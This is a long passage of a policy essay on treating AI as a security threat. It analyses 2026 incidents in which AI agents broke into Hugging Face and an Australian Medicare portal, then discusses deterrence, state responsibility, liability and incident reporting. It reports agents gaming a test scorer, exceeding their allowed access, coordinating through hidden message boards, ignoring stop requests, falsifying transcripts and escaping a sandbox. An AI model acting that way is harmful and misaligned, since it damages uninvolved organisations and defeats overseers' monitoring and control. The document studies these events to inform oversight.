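UNDP's best-known survey finding, from the 2022 special report, is that six in seven people worldwide felt insecure. This includes people who felt moderately insecure as well as those who felt very insecure. UNDP used answers to the World Values Survey, which interviews national samples in dozens of countries. It combined questions about worries, such as losing a job or living through a war, with questions about experience, such as going without food or medicine.

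None of those questions was about AI, and most of the interviews took place before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the figure cannot show that AI makes people feel insecure. It might even be a misleading measure of danger in general. UNDP found that people with some of the best health, wealth and education reported more anxiety than ten years earlier. The survey cannot show whether they had noticed real dangers that income figures miss or had followed more bad news.

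For the 2025 report, UNDP asked people about AI. UN News reports that about 60% expected it to affect their work positively and create opportunities. In countries with low and medium levels of development, 70% expected it to make them more productive. These answers are about work, and someone who expects AI to help them there may still fear that an AI system will leave their city without power.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. Those who were concerned could have been thinking of cheating at school, lost jobs, fake videos or human extinction. The question did not mention national security, so the result does not show public support for treating AI as a security threat.

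Surveys that do ask about threats have a different limitation. New America compared three: the Chicago Council's annual survey of Americans, a Pew survey, and a poll of international relations scholars. All three listed dangers and asked which were critical or major threats to the United States. Respondents could not choose a danger that was not listed, and many surveys had only recently begun to include pandemics. Similarly, a survey that does not list AI cannot measure fear of it.

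The threats that Americans most often called critical changed quickly. Epidemics were in the top ten in 1998 but had dropped out by 2010, and COVID-19 came first in 2020. A new pandemic was still a danger in 2010, but either people had stopped thinking about it or the lists no longer mentioned it.

Political party also affected the answers. In 2019, 78% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats called large numbers of immigrants and refugees a critical threat. New America attributes much of this divide to signals from political leaders. In Pew's 2020 survey, worry about infectious disease rose after President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. The declaration may have alarmed people, but the virus was also spreading fast that month, so it is unclear from the timing alone which mattered more.

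New America also read opinion articles about COVID-19 and national security. At first many writers thought the pandemic might change what security meant, but within a couple of months most had returned to familiar subjects such as the rise of China and the future of globalisation. They had come to treat a virus with no intentions as part of the rivalry between great powers, and the same could happen with an AI accident during a dispute with Beijing.

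Felt insecurity still has practical consequences, even where it is a poor measure of the danger. In UNDP's data, people who felt more insecure were three times less likely to find others trustworthy. Insecurity may erode trust, distrust may make people feel insecure, or crime and poverty may produce both. In any of these cases, a government would find it harder where few people trusted one another to get the public to follow instructions during an AI failure, such as an instruction to ignore forged emergency messages.

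## What incidents with no human attacker show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. Similar incidents became known the same year, so officials no longer had to rely on hypothetical cases, such as an agent that blacks out a city.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety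 organisation. They report that the instructions clearly ruled out any route except the specified weakness.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some that were stuck looked for ways to cheat.

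They found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Some assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day hundreds of agents began working on the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

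The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained the flags, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

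Hugging Face's investigators had a slightly different explanation. They thought the agent was after datasets and reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better supported because they also had the agents' messages and reasoning, while the investigators had mainly the traces left on their own servers. In both accounts, the agents did not set out to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

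These descriptions of motive rely largely on the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. This text often helps predict what an agent will do next, but it may leave out some of what produced the behaviour.

The same text contains evidence that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission to continue. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. A few refused, calling the activity unethical, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

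The direct harm was limited. IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents took credentials for several of the company's systems, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to cybersecurity tests. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents spent six days breaking further into OpenAI's own research systems.

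### Who answered for it

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the threat well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

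Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some earlier signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the software store and shut it down. The managers who dealt with the outage did not understand what the messages meant. Their staff rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, newly launched agents had set up another board.

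OpenAI also ran the test without many of the safeguards it gives to customers. It had systems for monitoring chains of thought but did not use them in this test. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. When it repeated the test with the software and standing instructions that normally surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

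American officials have directed their demands at the company:

- In August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight". A coalition of 15 states also demanded information.
- In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that he called the leadership's decisions "reckless".
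- In November, Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that the state's justice department had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a year after approving its conversion to a for-profit structure.
- On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law on unfair competition.

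An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation reportedly began before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, so the breach cannot fully explain it.

Some of these officials describe the events imprecisely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, although the company was testing it internally and never meant to release it. In legal terms, though, officials have consistently treated the breach as a company's failure to control its product, and none of these actions describes the agents as an enemy or the breach as an attack on the United States.

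### The Medicare portal in Australia

A hacking test is an unusual place to look for misconduct because the agents' job is to break into systems. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent had the harmless task of researching public spending on health care. On 18 June 2026 it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. It also entered other government systems, though press accounts differ on how many.

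OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The company described the breach as unintentional. Patients apparently lost nothing, and the agent was looking for the kind of information that the government largely publishes.

The delay in reporting caused more anger than the access itself. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, says that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention it when he met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September. Nine days later the company sent a five-paragraph email to a government mailbox that staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays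 and worries in Canberra too.

SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised in late September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee on AI. At the hearing in October, Kwon acknowledged that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have told those affected much sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and conceded that until then they would decide for themselves whether to tell anyone.

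The Australian government described its incident in terms closer to those of an attack. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated government websites". The rapid review that followed involved the country's signals intelligence agency and its cyber security coordinator. But the prime minister also called the incident minor, and the government's main response was to plan new duties for AI companies.

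Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the agent's actions were legal. If a person had entered the same portal in the same way, the police might well have asked who it was and what they wanted, but with an agent it was unclear whose state of mind they would have to prove.

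### Tests that went wrong elsewhere

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one for internal use. Mythos 5 produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said it had misconfigured the tests. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

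Misconfiguration affects how to interpret such a case. Suppose a tester tells a model to break into a practice network but connects it to a real company by mistake. If nothing indicates to the model that the company is real, it is following its instructions in the wrong place, and the fault is almost entirely the tester's. If the model identifies the company as real and continues, the case is closer to the one at Hugging Face, although the harm to the company is the same in both cases.

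The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. This evidence is valuable because the Institute was not testing its own product. Wijk and colleagues, citing an incident report by the Institute, note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so the behaviour does not seem to be unique to OpenAI's research model.

### GTG-1002, where people gave the orders

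In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. The operators told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

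Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, such as to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. The operation looks much like the Hugging Face breach in terms of who typed the commands, but the operators of GTG-1002 wanted the stolen information, while nobody at OpenAI wanted anything from Hugging Face.

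The table applies the earlier distinction between causing, carrying out and intending a harm.

| Case | What people asked the system to do | Human cause | Human carries out the act | Human intends the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Solve hacking exercises in isolation | Yes | No | No |
| Medicare portal | Research public health spending | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Take cybersecurity tests | Yes | No | No |
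| UK Institute's runs | Take tests within set limits | Yes | No | No |
| GTG-1002 | Spy on about 30 organisations | Yes | Partly | Yes |

GTG-1002 is an ordinary human threat that used an unusual tool. The other four incidents are non-human in the sense that matters most to security officials, because no hostile person, group or state was behind them. But people still played a part in all four, unlike in an asteroid strike. At Hugging Face, for example, people had set impossible tasks by mistake.

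### How far the evidence goes

The 2026 cases show that AI agents can harm organisations that had nothing to do with their task, even when no person ordered or wanted it. Before 2026 this was mostly a prediction. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" and refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

These incidents do not show hostility to a state. The agent in Australia entered government systems while looking for statistics, apparently only because a government website held them. At Hugging Face, the agents were focused on a scoring program. Singer's formula would have scored both threats at about zero while the break-ins were under way.

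The incidents also do not show a lasting loss of control, at least if that requires people to try to stop a system and fail. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on the day of the alert, and later deactivated and encrypted the research model. It had not stopped the agents for most of July because it did not know what they were doing. That failure is less serious, but it is not reassuring, because a company can stop an agent only if it notices in time and still controls the machines. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers.

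No one knows how often such acts occur. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, but more than 90% of those already active on the message board took part. Neither figure measures how likely a single agent is to attack someone, because the agents copied and encouraged one another, so one discovery could draw in hundreds.

The Institute's result has fewer of these problems, but it rests on a small sample. Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. Even if those runs were a fair sample of similar tests, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 15% because of chance alone. The rate for agents that book travel or sort invoices could be far lower. The 19 actions came from only 10 runs, so they should not count as 19 separate pieces of evidence.

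The total number of cases is probably higher than the number made public. IBTimes UK reports California's claim that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested the claim, and the figure does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that stole passwords.

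Ordinary users are unlikely to see the same behaviour, because OpenAI had removed safeguards for the tests, given the agents hacking tasks and let them reason at enormous length. But even safeguards that reduced intrusions by a factor of 100 would leave some. If 5% of test runs led to an intrusion, the rate with safeguards would be 1 in 2,000, and a company that ran a million such tasks would still have 500 intrusions. The Medicare agent, by contrast, had an innocent research task.

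Nearly all of the evidence comes from the developers. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The investigators could not query the main model, and their remit did not include assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

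Wijk and colleagues also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, and they gave most of this work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deceived Hugging Face by giving a harmful change an innocent description. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently as experiments. Wijk and colleagues found no larger deception but could not rule it out.

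In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent inquiry while setting very restrictive terms. The reader wanted the investigators to have the kind of access that American air crash investigators get. The criticism is fair, although the investigators did publish findings that embarrass the company. Less is known about the Medicare case because the Australian government published its review's 18 recommendations without the findings. A smaller detail also needed correction. Kwon told the hearing that he did not think staff had used AI to write the notification email, but offered to check. Days later, Guardian Australia reported that they had used it for parts of the text.

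### Negligence or a new kind of actor

Bonta blames OpenAI rather than rogue machines. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth before safety. The missed signals in May, the lack of monitoring and the decision to restart the tests support his view. In Floyd's terms, this would be an agent-caused threat that arose from neglect. OpenAI could answer that nobody had foreseen the particular flaws the agents combined, some of which the software's makers did not know about. But it knew that models cheat on tests, and it had warned for years about AI-powered cyberattacks.

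OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's disclosures lend this some support, though a fault common in an industry can still be negligent. Each side also has an interest in its account, since Bonta needs a defendant and a company facing lawsuits benefits if people see the problem as a general property of the technology.

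The case for a new kind of actor rests on what the agents did once they were loose. Unlike a leaking chemical plant, they divided the work, warned newcomers about mistakes and persuaded doubters. When the company repaired its software store, they found another way in. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, meaning that the fault lay in the models' behaviour as well as in the barriers around them. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, by one of the outside investigators writing in a personal capacity, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and adds that it might be the last.

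It is harder to identify who or what this actor would be. The agents that rebuilt the message board came from new test runs, so no single agent had to survive for the behaviour to return. The attack faded on 12 July after the runs of its main coordinators ended, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Agents got in one another's way, ignored requests to stop and disagreed about ethics. They acted more from a shared temptation than from an organised plan, and fell well short of the "independent actor on the global stage" that Mitre described to the Senate.

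The two readings are compatible because they explain different things. Negligence explains why the agents had the opportunity and why OpenAI should answer for the harm, while treating the agents as having goals helps a defender at Hugging Face predict what several hundred of them will try next. An incident alleged in California's complaint supports both readings. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent allegedly escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The company detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it allegedly continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in.

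## Which security instruments work without a human adversary

When somebody attacks a country, its government can name the culprit, threaten retaliation, bargain, spy or fight back. These instruments all rely on something about the attacker, such as a fear of loss or a plan. Threats with no actor behind them, such as pandemics, have neither, but the case of an AI agent acting on its own is less clear. Other instruments, such as backup systems and safety rules, work without an attacker.

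Suppose a freight company in Country A uses an AI agent to plan cheaper deliveries of medical supplies. The agent runs on a model rented from a developer in the same country. It finds that a hospital network in Country B holds delivery records it needs, and breaks into the network's computers. While copying the records, it corrupts the patient database. Twelve hospitals cancel operations for nine days, and a patient dies because an ambulance must drive to a more distant hospital. Nobody at the company ordered the break-in, and Country A's government did not know the agent existed. Copies of the agent are still running on rented servers in Country A.

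| Instrument | What it needs | Whether the agent provides it | Whom else it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Somebody to name and hold responsible | No | The company or the developer |
| Deterrence | Somebody with something to lose | Hardly | The company, the developer or Country A |
| Negotiation | Somebody who can make and keep a promise | Not reliably | The company or Country A |
| Intelligence | An intention to discover | In part | Managers and officials who know about the agent |
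| Armed self-defence | An armed attack attributable to someone | No | Country A, but only if it is responsible |
| Liability | A defendant, who need not be hostile | No | The company or the developer |
| Resilience, safety standards, incident reporting | No opponent | Not needed | Hospitals, companies and regulators |

### Naming, deterring, bargaining and spying

Country B's investigators might discover within hours that software had carried out the break-in, but not whose software it was. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face could say only that its attacker resembled an automated framework used in security research, and could not identify the model behind it until OpenAI came forward. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify the authorities before it knows whether a criminal gang, a state or a laboratory's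 test was responsible.

Naming the agent would not help the hospitals much, because an agent cannot pay compensation, and it might even help the freight company deflect blame. Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* reports that many observers saw OpenAI's phrase "unprecedented cyber incident" as an attempt to shift blame from its executives and engineers to its AI. Attribution becomes useful once it identifies the freight company, which can switch the agent off.

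Deterrence works on an opponent who weighs a threatened loss against an expected gain. The agent owns nothing, cannot go to prison, and would probably never receive a public threat from Country B. Its developer can train it to avoid break-ins by penalising them, but that changes the system beforehand and does not depend on any threat from Country B. The company has money, customers and managers, so Country B can at least try to deter other companies from similar carelessness.

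A ransomware gang that locks a hospital's files has a reason to unlock them after payment, because future victims would not pay a gang that cheated. The agent has no such reputation to protect. It might promise in writing to leave the hospitals alone, but a copy started an hour later might have no record of the promise. Country B would do better to negotiate with Country A over evidence and a shutdown, and a channel like the one between Washington and Beijing could help.

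Spies look for intentions that people conceal. Nobody gave the agent a secret order, so the best evidence of what it will do next is in its instructions, its logs and the text it produced as it worked. The company has all of these, and Country B can ask for them, seek a court order or steal them. Country B's intelligence service would be more useful for narrow questions, such as whether managers knew of earlier break-ins or whether an official in Country A ignored a warning. Rovner recommended the same kind of narrow question on climate change.

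### When a state may use armed force

Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that their "scale and effects" distinguish them from a mere frontier incident.

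International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) goes a little too far in taking this to mean that the intentions behind an operation do not count. Intention is not the main test, but a victim without evidence of it has a weaker case. In the same judgment, the court said it knew too little about the circumstances and "possible motivations" of some border incursions to decide whether they were armed attacks. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, it noted the lack of proof that whoever laid a certain mine had meant to harm American ships.

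Country B would struggle to meet the threshold anyway. One death and nine days of cancelled operations are serious, but few governments would call them an armed attack. States also disagree about whether destroying data without physical damage counts as force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number say it can if the effects are comparable to a conventional attack.

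Country B would also have to say who had attacked it. Article 51 does not specify that the attacker must be a state, but in 2004 the court described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another. The United States and some of its allies claim a wider right to strike armed groups, such as Islamic State in Syria, when the host government is unwilling or unable to stop them. A freight company is not an armed group, and no court has treated software as an attacker in its own right.

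Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) frames the test of necessity as whether the victim has any reasonable alternative to armed force. Country B has one, because it can telephone the company. If the agent had copied itself to ten countries and nobody could stop it, the alternatives would be worse, but the case for missiles would also be weaker, because a strike on one data centre would leave the other copies running and cut off everybody else who used the building.

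The legal position changes if the agent belongs to a government. Suppose Country A's intelligence service sent the agent to spy on Country B's health ministry, and it disabled the hospitals by mistake. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that AI makes autonomous cyber tools more likely to have such unintended effects. According to Buchan, most writers hold that a state breaks the ban on force only if it acts intentionally, and the few who examine the point closely usually require that it intended to use force against the state it harmed. On their view, Country A has not used force, because it meant only to spy.

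Buchan disagrees, arguing that the Charter's ban on force applies whether or not the state was at fault. One argument for requiring intention is that the ban replaced the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which condemned war as "an instrument of national policy", and a state can hardly pursue a policy by accident. Buchan replies that the Pact is a poor guide to the Charter because it covered only war, while the Charter forbids force in general. Another argument is that threatening force requires intention, so using force must too. Buchan answers that these are separate wrongs, each with its own conditions.

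These replies weaken the case for requiring intention, but they do not show that intention is unnecessary. Requiring it would let any government blame its software, but without that requirement, a malfunction during a crisis could put a state in breach of one of the most serious rules in international law. This risk is smaller than it looks, because a state may respond with armed force only to a use of force grave enough to be an armed attack.

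### When a state answers for a private company's agent

The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on state responsibility in articles it completed in 2001. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations. Article 4, as Alternatives Humanitaires explains, attributes the conduct of state organs, such as the armed forces, to the state. Other articles do the same for the conduct of bodies that exercise governmental authority, the conduct of people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and conduct that a state later adopts as its own.

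None of these covers the freight company. Licensing or taxing a business does not make a government responsible for it, and even close support may not be enough. In the *Nicaragua* case, the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it lacked effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

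According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the legal scholar Jaemin Lee thinks AI may eventually exceed human control so far that holding its creator or owner responsible becomes problematic. The article replies that the existing rules can still establish responsibility, directly or indirectly. This reply is persuasive for an army's agent, because a state is already responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders, and it would be odd if it were not responsible for a machine that the soldier had switched on.

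Country A may still be responsible for its own inaction. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It said that every state must not knowingly allow its territory "to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States". This duty, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a state that knows of serious harm coming from its territory to take the measures reasonably open to it, even if they do not succeed.

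Under this rule, Country A did nothing wrong while it was unaware of the agent. If Country B's government calls on the second day with the servers' addresses, Country A has to act, for example by ordering the company to shut them down. If it does nothing for a week, it may be responsible for failing to prevent that week's harm, but not for the original break-in. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty also covers what a state should have known, which could matter if Country A's regulators had ignored complaints about the company.

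The duty is also less certain for computers than for mines. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included a version of it among voluntary norms for cyberspace. The Netherlands and Germany treat it as binding in cyberspace, while Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish such a rule. The comparison with mines is also imperfect because somebody laid the mines on purpose.

An older air pollution case is a closer match. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged crops and trees across the border in the state of Washington, though nobody intended it. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct and ordered controls on its emissions. However, both governments had agreed to the arbitration, and Country A might not.

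The 2001 articles also recognise a plea of necessity, which does not require wrongdoing by anyone. A state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if it does not seriously impair another state's essential interests. The commission's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil. Country B might use the plea to justify deleting the agent from a server in Country A, if nobody there would do it and the agent was still disrupting the hospitals. The plea cannot excuse a violation of the ban on aggression. Country B also could not yet claim that deleting the agent itself was the only way, because it could still telephone the company.

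### Liability without intent

Criminal law often requires intent, so it fits the hospital case poorly. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* notes that the main US computer crime statute requires intent and suggests that negligence may better fit an intrusion that nobody ordered. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* points to a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, because it is unclear whether negligently releasing a harmful system is an offence.

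In a civil claim, the hospitals would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. An American test, from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose monitoring the agent would cost $200,000 a year and remove a 1% yearly chance of $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, which is more than the cost of monitoring, so a company that doesn't monitor the agent is negligent under this test.

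Liability can also deter, but only up to the amount the company can pay. If the freight company has assets of $5 million, its expected loss is at most $50,000 a year, so skipping the monitoring is more profitable. A law requiring insurance for the full $50 million would change this, because an insurer would charge an unmonitored company around $500,000 a year. Many countries already require nuclear operators to carry insurance and hold them liable without proof of fault. The hospitals would still have to pay to sue abroad, and no court would rule within the nine days.

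### Reporting what happened

People can report an incident much sooner than they can sue over it, because they do not need to know who was to blame. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a legal regime for the most capable AI systems after their public release.

1. Before release, the provider writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakens a claim in this document is an incident.
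2. The provider notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency coordinates containment if necessary.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the system and its records, and can require all relevant providers to improve their safeguards.

The definition of an incident does not require a human adversary, though there is one in Ortega's worked example, where a person uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to the staff of an electricity grid. Suppose the developer of the freight agent's model had claimed that the model does not break into computers when given ordinary business tasks. The hospital break-in would weaken that claim whatever caused it, so the developer would have to report the break-in.

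The proposal borrows from industries in which one accident can kill thousands. American nuclear plants must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories must report the escape of an engineered organism within 24 hours, and airlines must report accidents immediately. The rules also cover near misses. In 2024 a nuclear plant operator reported that a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

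Nuclear power and aviation also give reasons for caution. New fire safety rules took until 1980 after the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, whereas AI developers replace their models several times a year. Air crash investigators can rely on the flight recorder because the aircraft does not alter its data, but agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified parts of their own transcripts. An agency investigating AI incidents would need records that the AI agents cannot access.

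Ortega acknowledges several limits. Providers could reduce their incidents by making fewer claims, so the agency might have to review each case before release. The regime covers only publicly released systems, although Ortega sees no reason in principle to exclude internal ones. It would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. The scheme is also domestic. Country A's agency would hear from the developer, but the proposal does not oblige the agency to tell the hospitals in Country B.

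Existing American laws are much narrower. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois, which share four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach qualified, since nobody was hurt and it is hard to say whether the agents deceived anyone.

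The hospital case might be reportable because a patient died. If no one had died, the agent's break-in probably would not be reportable, even though it would reveal just as much about the danger. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities or expose a failure of safeguards. They also want the laws to cover models that companies use only internally. To keep the burden small, a company could send a brief notice during the emergency and the details afterwards. Officials would still depend on the company noticing the incident, which OpenAI was slow to do.

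### Preparing for an agent that nobody can stop

Calling the company works only while someone there can switch the agent off. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. He divides the task into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that less depends on the response).

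For the hospitals, resilience means being able to treat patients without the network. If they kept tested backups and could restore files in one day instead of nine, they would lose 12 hospital-days of operations instead of 108. The reduction would be the same if a criminal, a flood or a faulty update had destroyed the database. Unlike a flood, the agent may find any backup it can reach through the network, so at least one copy should be offline.

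Hugging Face's repairs were also useful against any intruder. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced credentials, tightened access to its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

RAND, which ran the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, has published several other studies of preparedness. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers in a simulated AI crisis. Such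 exercises can reveal, for example, that two ministries each expect the other to take charge.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic case for resilience. It argues that if damaging AI incidents become permanent, a country's advantage from AI will depend on its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $30 billion to incidents would be worse off than one that gains $80 billion and loses $5 billion. This gives a government preoccupied with China a reason to spend money on protection against dangers from other sources.

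Some governments already plan for AI emergencies without naming an enemy. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, judged that the US AI Action Plan left gaps in the government's readiness to contain serious incidents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic are paying more attention to loss of control over AI, including in California's law.

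There is little evidence yet on which measures work best. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, call the effectiveness of legal and policy measures uncertain. Their survey of 24 American specialists can establish how well specialists expect the measures to work, but not how well they would work.

### A deterrence strategy aimed at rival states

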